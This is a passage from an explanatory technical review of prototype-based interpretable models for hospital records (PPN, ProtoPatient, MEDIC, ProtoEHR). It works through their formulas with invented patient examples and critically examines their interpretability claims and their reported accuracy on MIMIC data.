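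Yu and colleagues made this choice deliberately, arguing that similarity alone leaves out essential information about the patient. A version of PPN that predicted from the similarities alone was less accurate. PPN's prototypes are a small number of real patients, but they explain only part of a prediction.

### One prototype for each diagnosis

ProtoPatient uses a patient's admission note to predict which of 1,266 diagnosis codes the hospital will assign by discharge. An average admission has 11 of these codes. Researchers reconstructed the 48,745 admission notes from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, keeping sections such as the chief complaint and family history. Doctors write these summaries at the end of the stay, so some hindsight may have got into the text.

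A single embedding for each patient does not work well when there are many possible diagnoses. The embedding of someone with both septicaemia and a broken hip would fall between the prototypes for the two conditions and might be close to neither. ProtoPatient therefore makes a separate embedding of the note for each diagnosis.

ProtoPatient starts with PubMedBERT, a language model trained on medical articles, which represents each word or fragment of a word as a list of numbers. ProtoPatient shortens each list to 256 numbers. It then uses label-wise attention, in which each diagnosis has its own learned attention vector for scoring every word in the note. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the words' lists is the note's embedding for that diagnosis. In the invented woman's note, the weights for septicaemia might fall mainly on "fever" and "low blood pressure",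 and those for coronary disease on "chest pain".

The program also uses the weights to choose which words to highlight for the doctor. But a word's numbers depend on the words around it, so a highlighted word may carry information from elsewhere in the note. This dependence on surrounding words helps the model handle abbreviations with several meanings. "SBP" can stand for systolic blood pressure or for spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, a serious infection, and only the context shows which one the doctor meant.

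ProtoPatient then measures the ordinary distance d between the note's embedding for a diagnosis and the prototype for that diagnosis:

score = σ(−d)

A distance can't be negative, so the score can never be higher than 0.5:

| Distance from the prototype | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

Even a patient who exactly matches the septicaemia prototype gets a score of 0.5. If a hospital treated the scores as probabilities and flagged every diagnosis above 50%, it would flag none. The cap also means the scores cannot be right for common conditions. If nine in ten patients with a certain kind of note have high blood pressure, the model still gives each of them 0.5 or less.

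The scores can still rank diagnoses by how closely they match. They can also rank patients by their risk of a single diagnosis. AUROC and AUPRC measure only this ranking of patients, so a model could do well on both and still have the problem. One fix would be to add a learned constant. With σ(3 − d), for example, a perfect match would score 0.95. A hospital could also convert the scores into probabilities by comparing them with how often patients turned out to have the diagnosis.

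Each prototype starts as the average embedding of all the training notes with its diagnosis. Training then moves it to where it best separates patients with the diagnosis from those without. Van Aken and colleagues let it move because a plain average ignores that some patients represent a disease better than others. Starting from the average halved the number of training steps.

ProtoPatient has no projection step. After training, the program finds the training note closest to each prototype and shows it to the doctor, but the score still depends on the distance to the prototype itself. Suppose the woman is at a distance of 1.0 from the prototype for septicaemia, and the closest training note is 0.8 from it in an unknown direction. The distance between the woman and that note could be anything from 0.2 to 1.8. Her score is 0.27, but a score based on her distance to the note shown would be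 between 0.14 and 0.45.

With one prototype per diagnosis, the doctor has only one comparison to check for each suggestion, although nobody would review all 1,266 prototypes in advance. But everyone with suspected pneumonia is compared with the same prototype, whether they are 25 or 85. Van Aken and colleagues call this a limitation, since most diseases present in several ways, and they propose adding more prototypes. Their program could also show the patients furthest from a prototype as examples of atypical cases. They also note as a limitation that the model scores each diagnosis separately and learns about links between diseases only indirectly, so the formula doesn't prevent it from giving high scores to two conflicting diagnoses.

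Unlike PPN, ProtoPatient computes the score entirely from the distance between the note's embedding and the prototype. The formula is simple enough to check on a calculator.

### Combinations of findings

A doctor who reads an example patient's whole chart has to guess which details the model used. MEDIC avoids this by using prototypes that contain only a few findings. One of its prototypes for people with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) consists of a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43 mg/dL, no enlarged liver, and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin.

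MEDIC works on tables with one row per patient, not sequences of visits. Karolczak and Stefanowski tested it on three small public datasets, including a cirrhosis dataset of 312 patients. The model first sorts each numerical value into one of three ranges, such as low, medium or high albumin. It then uses learned masks to pick out small sets of findings, called parts, and a small network turns each part into an embedding. For each prototype, MEDIC finds the patient's closest part and records the distance. A final layer weights these distances to predict the outcome.

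The program learns the ranges along with everything else, which is difficult because a sharp boundary gives it nothing to work with. If a patient's albumin is 3.65 g/dL and the boundary moves from 3.70 to 3.69, the patient stays in the same range and the prediction does not change, so the program cannot tell whether the move was an improvement. MEDIC therefore begins with fuzzy ranges. Each range has a centre μ, and a value x belongs partly to all three ranges, in proportion to

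exp(−(x − μ)² / 2b²)

where b is a learned width. Suppose the centres for albumin are 3.60, 3.80 and 3.84 and b is 0.1. A value of 3.65 then counts as 64% low, 24% medium and 12% high. Any small shift in a centre changes these shares and therefore the prediction. When the ranges later become sharp, each boundary lies halfway between two centres, here at 3.70 and 3.82, and 3.65 is simply low.

Training has three stages:

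1. The program trains the whole network with fuzzy ranges and freely moving prototypes. One penalty makes each mask use few findings, and another keeps the prototypes apart.
2. It fixes the boundaries, makes the ranges sharp and rounds the masks so that each finding is either in a part or out of it. It then retrains the rest of the network on the simplified data.
3. It replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real patient's record. The prototypes then stay fixed while the final layer readjusts its weights, as in ProtoPNet.

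MEDIC learned the albumin example's boundaries of 3.70 and 3.82 g/dL from the cirrhosis data, but the centres and width are invented. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that 3.70 is close to the clinical lower limit of 3.5. A patient with an albumin of 3.6 would be normal by the clinical limit but low by MEDIC's boundary. The other close match they report is for triglycerides, where MEDIC's boundary is 137 mg/dL and the clinical limit is 150.

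Karolczak and Stefanowski also count prothrombin time, a measure of how fast blood clots, as agreeing with clinical practice, because MEDIC's boundaries of 10.52 and 10.93 seconds lie within the normal range of 10 to 13. But these boundaries do not separate normal from abnormal results, since MEDIC puts a normal time of 12 seconds in the same range as a dangerously slow 20. For copper, the lower boundary is −8.98, which no patient's level could fall below, so the model in effect uses only two ranges. Karolczak and Stefanowski see this as a sign that the network can drop a range it does not need.

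For cirrhosis, MEDIC could have used 52 prototypes but finished training with 14 that its developers count as distinct, and two of those have identical conditions in the published list. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in ProSeNet, where duplicates often appeared once there were more than two or three times as many prototypes as outcomes. In MEDIC the duplicates are easy to spot, because each prototype is a short list. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend tuning the model until prototypes have fewer than about five to seven findings, though the longest of the 14 has nine.

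Short lists also make another problem visible, one that would be much harder to notice in a latent space. Five of the 14 prototypes include the number of days from when the patient joined the study until death, a liver transplant or the end of the study. This number depends partly on the outcome MEDIC is supposed to predict, and a doctor seeing a new patient would not have it.

MEDIC meets all three conditions, but a patient who is similar to a prototype does not necessarily have the findings in the list. The model compares embeddings, and the small network that produces them can place two different sets of findings close together. A part of the patient's record about cholesterol could be the closest match for a prototype about bilirubin. A patient can also be rated very similar to a prototype while failing some of the prototype's conditions, as in Karolczak and Stefanowski's worked example.

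ProtoPal, the Japanese check-up system, avoids embeddings by comparing people's measurements directly. Its training method, learning vector quantization, is older than prototype layers. For each person in the training data, the program finds the nearest prototype with the same label, at distance d₁, and the nearest with the opposite label, at distance d₂. It then moves the prototypes to reduce

(d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

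For a person with diabetes who is 1 unit from a diseased prototype and 3 units from a healthy one, this comes to −0.5. Moving the diseased prototype closer or the healthy one further away lowers the value further. The prototypes therefore end up where they best separate the sick from the healthy, which may not be where the most typical patients are.

A doctor can read such a prototype as an ordinary set of test results, but checking a patient's distance from it is harder. Rana and colleagues use tangent distance, which excludes differences between people along certain learned directions, such as a particular joint change in weight and blood pressure. Two people with quite different results can therefore be the same distance from a prototype, and a doctor would need to know the excluded directions to see why.

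## How can codes, visits and patients each have their own prototypes?

The models described so far each have prototypes for one kind of thing, such as whole patients or small sets of findings. Cai and colleagues gave their model, ProtoEHR, separate prototypes for codes, visits and patients because they expected similarities at every level to help prediction. Patients may share habits, such as smoking, that lead to the same diseases. Two visits may have the same purpose, such as emergency care or collecting a prescription. Two codes may concern the same disease process.

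ProtoEHR works upwards from codes to visits to the patient. At each level, it first makes an embedding without prototypes, then adjusts it using that level's prototypes. Finally, it combines the prototypes from all three levels to make a prediction.

| Level | Source of the first embedding | Numbers of prototypes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A graph of relations between codes | 32, 64 |
| Visit | The average of the visit's codes | 4, 8, 16, 32 |
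| Patient | The latest visit, combined with earlier ones | 2, 4, 8, 16 |

Cai and colleagues chose among these numbers by searching for the best performance, without considering readability. Their charts for the length-of-stay task show prototypes numbered from 0 up to 31 for codes and up to 15 each for visits and patients, so that version of the model had at least 64 prototypes. A doctor could get to know 16 types of patient, but would also have at least 48 code and visit prototypes to learn.

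Length of stay is also the best task for following the invented 67-year-old woman through the model, because its input includes both of her visits. Her second stay lasted nine days, so the correct class is stays of more than one week and up to two weeks.

### A graph of relations between codes

ProtoEHR uses 708 broad categories of codes in MIMIC-IV. The category names match those in the Clinical Classifications Software, an American scheme that groups the thousands of ICD codes. The woman's "410.71 heart attack" would fall into a category for heart attacks in general.

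Some categories are medically related even if few patients have both. To give the model this knowledge, Cai and colleagues had language models build a knowledge graph, which is a network of statements such as "insulin treats type 1 diabetes". They built it in three steps:

1. Llama 3 70B, an openly available language model, considered pairs of codes and proposed relations between them. This produced 398,555 statements.
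2. GPT-4 judged a sample of 30,000 statements and accepted 14,378. Cai and colleagues trained a small classifier on these judgements and used it to score the remaining statements. They kept the 71,890 with the highest scores, five times the number GPT-4 had accepted, for a total of 86,268.
3. A clustering program merged relations with similar wording, such as "is treated with" and "is treated using". This cut the number of distinct relations from 2,330 to 269. Similar wording can hide opposite meanings, as in "be not typically associated with" and "be often associated with", so a language model checked the clusters for contradictions.

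GPT-4 rejected just over half of the statements it judged, so the graph's quality depends heavily on the filtering. Cai and colleagues tested whether Llama's answers were stable by asking it five times about each pair from a random set of 100 codes. The embeddings of the five answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. However, a language model can give the same wrong answer five times, and an embedding may place "often associated" close to "not typically associated", a problem they had to correct in the third step. Having clinicians check a few hundred statements from the finished graph would give better evidence that it is accurate.

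A graph network called CompGCN then turns the graph into embeddings. In each round, it updates every code using the codes linked to it:

new embedding of code v = f( Σ W φ(cᵤ, r) )

The sum runs over each neighbouring code u, with embedding cᵤ, and the relation r that links it to v. W is a table of learned weights and f is a simple non-linear function. The function φ, called circular correlation, combines the neighbour with the relation. For embeddings of two numbers, it gives

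φ(c, r) = (c₁r₁ + c₂r₂, c₁r₂ + c₂r₁)

Suppose insulin's embedding is (1, 2), and the relations "treats" and "can cause" are (3, 1) and (1, −1). Insulin then contributes differently to the embeddings of two conditions: (5, 7) to diabetes, which it treats, and (−1, 1) to low blood sugar, which it can cause.

The graph has about 120 statements for every code, and Cai and colleagues tried between one and four rounds of updating. After two rounds, the embedding of septicaemia also includes information from its neighbours' neighbours. Without the graph, the AUPRC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV nearly halved, so anyone testing ProtoEHR independently would need the same graph. MedX-PKU's *OneEHR*, a software package for health-record experiments, includes a model named "protoehr" but gives it a built-in lightweight graph unless the user supplies another.

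### From codes to visits to a patient

After the code-level prototypes have adjusted the codes' embeddings, ProtoEHR averages those embeddings within each visit. The woman's second visit has five codes, so each makes up a fifth of the average. Visits in MIMIC-IV have 21.6 codes on average, so a single diagnosis typically makes up about 5% of the visit's embedding, however serious it is. Averaging also discards the order of events within the visit.

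The visit-level prototypes then adjust each visit's embedding. A Transformer, a network that updates each item in a sequence using the others, combines the visits. Cai and colleagues keep only its output for the latest visit as the patient's embedding, because they expect recent visits to matter most. The woman's first visit affects her embedding only through what the Transformer carries over from it. Finally, the patient-level prototypes adjust the patient's embedding.

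### How the prototypes adjust an embedding

The prototypes at each level start as random lists of numbers, and training adjusts them. ProtoEHR uses them in two steps, with the same formulas at all three levels. Cai and colleagues call the first step prototype learning. It takes information from the codes, visits or patients at that level and puts it into the prototypes:

Ĥ = softmax( (HQ)(X′K)ᵀ / √d ) X′V

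H is a table with one row for each prototype, and X′ is a table with one row for each code, visit or patient. Q, K and V are tables of learned parameters, and d is the length of an embedding. The calculation, known as cross-attention, scores every prototype against every row of X′, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to combine the rows of X′ into a new version of each prototype, called an enhanced prototype. H affects only these weights, so the enhanced prototypes are mixtures of the embeddings in X′.

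The second step, prototype infusion, adds the enhanced prototypes back to each embedding:

x = x′ + (1/m) Σⱼ αⱼWĥⱼ

αⱼ = exp(cos(x′, ĥⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(x′, ĥₖ))

Here x′ is the embedding before the adjustment and x is the embedding after it. There are m prototypes, ĥⱼ is the enhanced version of prototype j, cos is the cosine similarity, and W is another table of learned weights.

Suppose the program processes the woman together with two men, using two patient-level prototypes, A and B. Suppose also that V and W leave the numbers unchanged, which keeps the arithmetic short.

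| | Embedding | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | (2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First man | (0, 2) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Second man | (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The enhanced version of A is (1.5, 0.5) and that of B is (0.4, 1.6). The woman's cosine similarity is 0.95 to A and 0.24 to B, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The weighted sum of the two prototypes is (1.14, 0.86). Dividing this sum by two, the number of prototypes, and adding the result to her embedding moves it from (2, 0) to (2.57, 0.43).

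The infusion step includes every prototype in each patient-level adjustment, so a doctor could not sum up the adjustment by naming a single similar type. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which limits the largest weight to 7.4 times the smallest. With 16 prototypes, even a patient whose embedding pointed exactly towards one prototype and directly away from the other 15 would give that prototype a weight of only 33%.

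### Whether other patients affect the result

Cai and colleagues took the idea for the infusion step from an image model, *ClusterFormer* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2023). The model divides each image into patches and groups them around centres calculated from that image, not from others in the batch. It then adds each centre back to each patch in proportion to its similarity to the patch.

The method is harder to apply to patients. A patient has many codes and often several visits, much as an image has many patches, but only one patient embedding, so forming patient-level groups requires embeddings from other patients. Cai and colleagues describe X′ only as the objects at a given level and don't specify which patients it includes. Since programs usually process patients in batches, X′ probably contains the patients in the current batch.

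If so, the woman's predicted length of stay could change with the patients processed alongside her. In the example above, if the program processed her alone, A and B would both equal (2, 0), because there would be no other patients to average. Her adjusted embedding would then be (3, 0) instead of (2.57, 0.43). These values assume that each prototype's weights add up to 1 across patients, as is usual in cross-attention. Liang and colleagues instead make each patch's weights add up to 1 across the centres. Under that rule, still processing her alone, A and B would be scaled copies of her own embedding and would be no more informative about similar patients.

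PyHealth's version of GRASP has a related problem, and the same kind of remedy would work here. A hospital could calculate the enhanced prototypes once from the training patients and save them. A simple test for the problem would be to run the same patient in several batches and compare the predictions. The problem need not arise at the code level, because the graph contains the same codes for every patient.

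### Combining the three levels

The last step uses the original prototypes in H, which stay fixed after training, and not the enhanced ones. If z is the woman's embedding and Hₜ holds the prototypes of level t (code, visit or patient), the program calculates

uₜ = softmax( (zQₜ)(HₜKₜ)ᵀ / √d ) HₜVₜ

The softmax gives the woman a weight for each prototype at that level, and these weights add up to 1. They are the "importance" scores that Cai and colleagues report. The result, uₜ, is the weighted average of the level's prototypes after Vₜ has transformed them. The program then mixes the three averages:

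final embedding = β꜀u꜀ + βᵥuᵥ + βₚuₚ

βₜ = exp(uₜ · w / τ) / Σ exp(u · w / τ)

The letters c, v and p stand for code, visit and patient, w is a learned list of numbers, and the sum in the second formula covers all three levels. The three β values add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how unequal they are. Suppose u · w is 1.0 for the patient level, 0.2 for the visit level and −0.5 for the code level. With τ = 1, the β values are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, respectively. With τ = 0.5, the patient level's β rises to 0.80.

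A final layer turns the final embedding into a score for each of the ten length-of-stay classes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final layer receives only a weighted mixture of prototypes, because the woman's own embedding z sets the weights but is not part of the mixture.

This stage compares every prototype, including those at the code level, with the whole patient. A high weight for code prototype 29 would mean that the woman's overall embedding matched it well, but would not show that septicaemia, insulin or any other code in her record was the reason.

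### Which level matters most

Cai and colleagues offer the β values as one form of interpretation. They averaged these values over the MIMIC-IV test patients for each task and found that patient-level prototypes had the most weight for predicting death. They consider this intuitive because predicting death depends on the patient's overall health.

The size of β is an uncertain guide to a level's importance, though, because β multiplies averages that may differ in size. A level with a large β may change the prediction less than one with a small β if its averages are fewer and smaller. For mortality, the levels looked more equal in another test, where removing the visit-level prototypes lowered the AUPRC from 0.170 to 0.135 and removing the patient-level ones lowered it to 0.136.

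Cai and colleagues also compared the diagnosis task with predicting the drugs prescribed in the latest visit. Visit-level prototypes had more weight in the diagnosis task. Cai and colleagues suspected that diagnoses recur from visit to visit more than drugs do, so they measured the overlap with the Jaccard score, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. The average overlap with the latest visit was 0.439 for diagnoses and 0.287 for drugs.

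The overlap supports the claim about recurrence, but it does not fully explain the weights. The visit-level prototypes are the same for every patient and do not store the patient's previous diagnoses, which reach the final step through her own embedding. Some overlap is also inevitable when a few diagnoses are very common, and comparing visits from different patients would show how much.

### Prototypes for long and short stays

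For each of the ten length-of-stay classes, Cai and colleagues averaged each prototype's weight across patients, and they charted the five most important prototypes at every level. Some weights rose steadily as stays got longer, while others fell. At the patient level, prototype 0's average weight rose from 0.0034 for the shortest stays to 0.62 for the longest, and prototype 13's fell from 0.18 to 0.0097.

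If a patient's weight were split equally among the 16 patient-level prototypes, each would get 0.0625. Prototype 0 gets about a twentieth of that in the shortest stays and ten times that in the longest. The woman's nine-day stay is in the second-longest class, so she might well have a high weight for prototype 0.

However, the model could hardly predict length of stay without a pattern like this. Information about a patient reaches the final layer only through her weights for the prototypes and the mix of levels. If those were the same for long and short stays, the predictions would be too. The changing weights show that the model uses prototypes to separate the classes, but not whether prototype 0 stands for a type of patient that a doctor would recognise.

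To answer it, Cai and colleagues took the 300 patients with the highest weight for each prototype and counted the codes in their latest visits. They published the five most frequent diagnoses and procedures for prototypes 0 and 13:

| | Prototype 0 (long stays) | Prototype 13 (short stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Unclassified codes; high blood pressure; abnormal blood fats; complications of surgery or other care; various kinds of aftercare | High blood pressure; nonspecific chest pain; unclassified codes; alcohol-related conditions; irregular heart rhythms |
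| Procedures | Other vascular catheterization, not heart; heart-lung bypass during open-heart surgery; tube or intravenous feeding; coronary artery bypass graft; other operations on vessels outside the head and neck | Various other tests; routine chest X-ray; heart tracing (ECG); various other treatments; other CT scans |

Cai and colleagues interpret the first list as severe conditions with a slow recovery, and the second as milder problems and routine tests. Prototype 0 might then be called "major heart surgery" and prototype 13 "chest pain that turned out not to be serious".

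The diagnoses only weakly support those names. High blood pressure and the leftover category of unclassified codes are the top two entries for prototype 0 and two of the top three for prototype 13. Both are listed because they are common, and they don't help distinguish the two groups.

A frequency list needs a comparison with patients in general, and Cai and colleagues give none. Suppose half of all patients have high blood pressure and 45% of prototype 0's group do. High blood pressure could still top the group's list, even though it is less common there than among all patients. If 2% of all patients and 20% of the group had a coronary bypass, the operation would rank much lower, but it would be ten times as common in the group as among all patients and far more informative about the prototype. Dividing each code's frequency in the group by its frequency among all patients would show these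 differences.

The procedures are more convincing because the two lists share none. Open-heart surgery is also much rarer than a chest X-ray, so its appearance among the five most frequent procedures probably reflects something particular about prototype 0's group. But without the frequencies, a reader cannot tell whether most of the 300 patients had heart surgery or only a few dozen.

The lists are harder to interpret because the 300 patients were chosen by softmax weight. This weight depends on how well a patient matches one prototype compared with the others, not on how good the match is. With only two prototypes, a patient with raw scores of 1 and −2 would have a weight of 95% for the first prototype, while a patient with scores of 4 and 4 would have a weight of 50%. The first patient would rank higher despite having a lower raw score for that prototype. In ProSeNet, by contrast, a patient's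 similarity to one prototype does not depend on the other prototypes.

Cai and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the lists to identify codes or conditions that "may have resulted in the deterioration of the patient's health". The lists cannot support a conclusion about causes, because they are based on counts of codes from the same stay whose length the model is predicting, and some of those codes may be consequences of a long stay. For example, a patient who remains in hospital for weeks has more time to develop a complication or to need tube feeding. The lists also describe the 300 patients as a group, so a new patient may have a high weight for prototype 0 without having had heart surgery.

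### Whether the weights form clusters

Cai and colleagues also tested the prototypes numerically. They took each test patient's list of weights at a given level, grouped the lists with K-means and calculated the silhouette score of the groups. For one patient, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to members of her own group and b is the average distance to members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they run into each other.

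| Level | Predicting death | Predicting length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Visit | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Patient | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Cai and colleagues take high scores as a sign that the prototypes capture real similarities among patients. They consider the score of 0.81 consistent with the importance of patient-level prototypes for predicting death. They also think the similar scores for length of stay show that all three levels contribute equally to that task.

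The silhouette score measures only how neatly the weights fall into groups, so it tests neither of these things. Suppose a faulty model gave half its patients, picked at random, a weight of 1 for prototype 0 and gave everyone else a weight of 1 for prototype 13. The score would be a perfect 1, although the groups would have no medical meaning and be useless for prediction. A more informative test would compare the diagnoses, ages or test results of patients in different groups, or check whether a second training run puts the same patients together.

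### Prototypes without exemplars

Cai and colleagues train ProtoEHR only to reduce its prediction error, without the penalties that ProSeNet uses to keep prototypes close to real cases and apart from each other. ProtoEHR also has no projection step, so none of its prototypes becomes the embedding of a real code, visit or patient.

The 300 highest-weighted patients, chosen after training, substitute for an exemplar, but they are available for only two of the patient-level prototypes. Cai and colleagues don't describe any code-level or visit-level prototype this way. A doctor could learn that visit prototype 14 had a high weight for her patient but could not find out what kind of visit it represents. Each PPN prototype, by comparison, comes with a patient's chart, and Karolczak and Stefanowski express their prototypes as readable findings.

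Le and colleagues call prototypes implicit when a model uses them to predict but they aren't tied to anything a person can interpret. The user can see how strongly a case matches each prototype, but not what the prototype represents. ProtoEHR's code-level and visit-level prototypes fit this description, and its patient-level ones nearly do.

ProtoEHR could use projection, since its prototypes and embeddings have the same length. For example, a code prototype could become the embedding of septicaemia, and a visit prototype could become the embedding of a particular emergency admission. But nothing in the training keeps the prototypes near real cases, so moving them could change the predictions considerably. The developers would probably first have to add a penalty like ProSeNet's evidence term, and then retrain the later layers.

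A newer model, ku-milab's *ProtoCare+* (2026), restores some of the missing constraints by including clustering and diversity constraints in training, but it has prototypes only for patients, not for codes or visits. It predicts future diagnoses using these prototypes and a medical knowledge graph. Each patient belongs partly to several prototypes. The model uses them to share information between patients, mainly to improve predictions for uncommon diseases, and to filter out parts of the graph that do not help with the task.

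## Do prototypes make predictions more or less accurate?

Prototype models for health records usually score slightly higher than the neural networks their developers compared them with, but several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest evidence that prototypes can reduce accuracy comes from PPN, which became less accurate on all three of its datasets when it predicted only from similarity to its prototypes. The main studies of prototype models on hospital records also don't include simple methods such as logistic regression, so they can't show whether prototypes justify the extra effort.

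### ProtoEHR's lead over its rivals

Cai and colleagues tested ProtoEHR on 5,453 patients from MIMIC-III and 51,473 from MIMIC-IV, keeping a fifth of each dataset for the final test. They compared it with six other neural networks, including GRASP. To estimate uncertainty, they redrew the test patients at random 100 times and rescored the models each time, a method called bootstrapping. The ± figures below are the standard deviations of those scores on MIMIC-IV. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only if both are high.

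| Task and score | ProtoEHR | Best rival | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, AUPRC | 0.170 ± 0.033 | 0.145 ± 0.029 (Deepr) | 0.6 |
| Readmission, AUPRC | 0.545 ± 0.009 | 0.544 ± 0.009 (AdaCare) | 0.1 |
| Length of stay, F1 | 0.319 ± 0.005 | 0.297 ± 0.004 (AdaCare) | 3.4 |
| Drugs prescribed, F1 | 0.600 ± 0.002 | 0.587 ± 0.002 (KerPrint) | 4.6 |
| Diagnoses, AUPRC | 0.785 ± 0.003 | 0.787 ± 0.003 (KerPrint) | −0.5 |

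The values in the last column are calculated as if the two models' errors were independent, and a value below about 2 could easily be chance. By that standard, ProtoEHR predicts length of stay and drugs better than its best rival and is level with it on the other three scores. The comparison is rough because both models were tested on the same patients, so a paired test could detect smaller differences. The bootstrap also rescored the same trained model every time, so it doesn't measure how much retraining the model would change the results.

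Cai and colleagues describe ProtoEHR's lead in predicting death as a 17.2% improvement, but that figure is relative. The absolute difference is 0.025 (0.170 against 0.145). Their 20.7% improvement on MIMIC-III is also relative, a rise from 0.092 to 0.111, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.037. On MIMIC-III readmission, the rival model StageNet had a higher AUPRC than ProtoEHR (0.352 against 0.330). Still, ProtoEHR came first or second on every score for all five tasks and both datasets, which would be surprising if it had no advantage.

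A competing model's score can depend heavily on who tests it. GRASP reached an AUROC of 0.696 for MIMIC-IV readmission in Cai and colleagues' tests. In *RePrompT* (2026), also for MIMIC-IV readmission, it scored 0.537, the lowest of seven models, and it had no advantage in predicting death. That study used PyHealth's version of GRASP, whose unstable groups may have lowered its score. Differences in how the two teams selected patients probably matter too. *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier investigation that could not reproduce most of the patient cohorts used in machine-learning studies. It is therefore best to compare scores within a single study, although even there developers have more reason to tune their own model than its rivals.

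### The code graph and the prototypes

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of ProtoEHR one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version of ProtoEHR | Death, AUPRC | Length of stay, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.170 ± 0.033 | 0.319 ± 0.005 |
| Without the code graph | 0.089 ± 0.015 | 0.292 ± 0.004 |
| Without code prototypes | 0.161 ± 0.036 | 0.302 ± 0.005 |
| Without visit prototypes | 0.135 ± 0.027 | 0.303 ± 0.005 |
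| Without patient prototypes | 0.136 ± 0.028 | 0.306 ± 0.005 |

ProtoEHR's accuracy depends more on its graph of relations between codes than on any one set of prototypes. Without the graph, it predicts death less well than all six rivals, even though it still has prototypes at every level, and it falls behind AdaCare on readmission and length of stay. Four of the rivals, including Deepr, AdaCare and GRASP, don't use a graph, so part of ProtoEHR's lead may come from the extra medical knowledge in its graph.

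However, the graph alone is not enough. Two competing models, KerPrint and GraphCare, used the same graph and scored only 0.106 and 0.092 for predicting death. GraphCare normally uses a much richer graph, and Cai and colleagues suggest that it performed worse without that graph.

Removing one of the three sets of prototypes lowers the length-of-stay score by two to three standard deviations, so the prototypes probably help there. The score for predicting death drops by about one standard deviation or less. Cai and colleagues did not test a version with no prototypes, which would be needed to measure their total contribution. The sets may partly substitute for each other, in which case removing one at a time understates their joint effect.

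Other work supports the idea that models benefit from knowing how codes are related, with or without prototypes. Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, gave two models without prototypes the official grouping of diagnosis codes into families. The AUROC for predicting readmission on MIMIC-IV rose from 0.681 to 0.692 in one model and from 0.699 to 0.711 in the other. Both gains are small but statistically significant.

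### The cost of predicting from similarities alone

PPN combines a patient's similarities to the prototypes with her test results. Yu and colleagues compared it with a reduced version that uses only the similarities, which is the version a doctor could follow. The scores below are AUPRCs. GRASP was the best of the other models on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Patients (with the outcome) | GRASP | PPN | PPN, similarities only |
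|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, death | 662 (258) | 0.733 ± 0.005 | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.671 ± 0.015 |
| Intensive care, sepsis | 40,336 (2,932) | 0.774 ± 0.002 | 0.801 ± 0.003 | 0.784 ± 0.002 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 21,139 (2,797) | 0.525 ± 0.002 | 0.542 ± 0.004 | 0.473 ± 0.008 |

The complete model scores 0.017 to 0.027 higher than GRASP. Restricting it to similarities to prototype patients lowers its score by 0.089 on the kidney dataset and 0.069 on MIMIC-III, three to four times its lead over GRASP. On MIMIC-III, the restricted model does worse than all six rivals. On the sepsis data, the restriction lowers the score by only 0.017, and the model still beats GRASP.

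The spreads look too small to include the chance variation from which patients were in the test set, especially with only 662 kidney patients. They more likely describe variation between repeated training runs. The two large losses in accuracy are still big enough to take seriously.

One likely reason for the losses is that the similarities leave out much of the information about each patient. On MIMIC-III, PPN represents each patient by 576 numbers, but the restricted model predicts from only eight similarities. Two patients can be equally similar to all eight prototypes and still differ in a blood result that affects their risk. The loss might be smaller for sepsis because PPN had 16 prototypes there, compared with six for kidney disease and eight for MIMIC-III, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

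These results are direct evidence on whether a model can be made readable without losing accuracy. The version of PPN that leads in the published results has prototypes that explain only part of each prediction. A hospital that required predictions it could trace entirely to the prototypes would get the scores in the last column. However, accuracy is harder to maintain in PPN because its prototypes have to be real patients and its clustering ignores who died. A model that trains its prototypes freely, or has more of them, might lose less accuracy.

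Prototypes seem to help PPN most when records are sparse. When Yu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the visits in the sepsis data, PPN's AUPRC was 6.8% higher than GRASP's.

### Rare diagnoses

ProtoPatient is the best counterexample to PPN, because it predicts from distances alone and still outperformed the baselines. Van Aken and colleagues averaged AUPRC over all 1,266 diagnoses, giving rare and common ones equal weight. ProtoPatient scored 0.212 ± 0.002, against 0.136 for the best baseline, an attention network called HAN. They conclude that "interpretability can be improved without compromising performance".

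AUROC improved most for diagnoses with at most 50 training notes. A prototype can start as the average of a few notes, which gives the model a usable reference point even when there are too few cases to learn a detailed pattern. Starting the attention vectors from words typical of the diagnosis also helped for diagnoses with fewer than ten notes, but it lowered the average AUPRC from 0.212 to 0.179.

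Much of ProtoPatient's success comes from its separate view of the note for each diagnosis. A plain prototype network without this feature had an AUPRC of only 0.099, below the 0.134 of PubMedBERT, the language model that ProtoPatient builds on. The fairest test of the prototypes themselves is to give PubMedBERT the same kind of attention and an ordinary output layer:

| Numbers per embedding | PubMedBERT with attention, AUROC | ProtoPatient, AUROC |
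|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.847 ± 0.005 | 0.869 ± 0.002 |
| 768 | 0.841 ± 0.003 | 0.836 ± 0.002 |

The prototypes add about 0.02 with short embeddings but make the model slightly worse with long ones. Prototypes can therefore improve accuracy, but whether they do depends on design choices, such as embedding length, that have little to do with readability.

A more accurate model can also have worse prototypes. In a study of electrocardiograms by Song and colleagues, a model called SupProto Direct predicted diagnoses better than their own model, but seven final-year medical students less consistently judged its prototypes to be good examples of the disease. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on health records.

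### Simpler models

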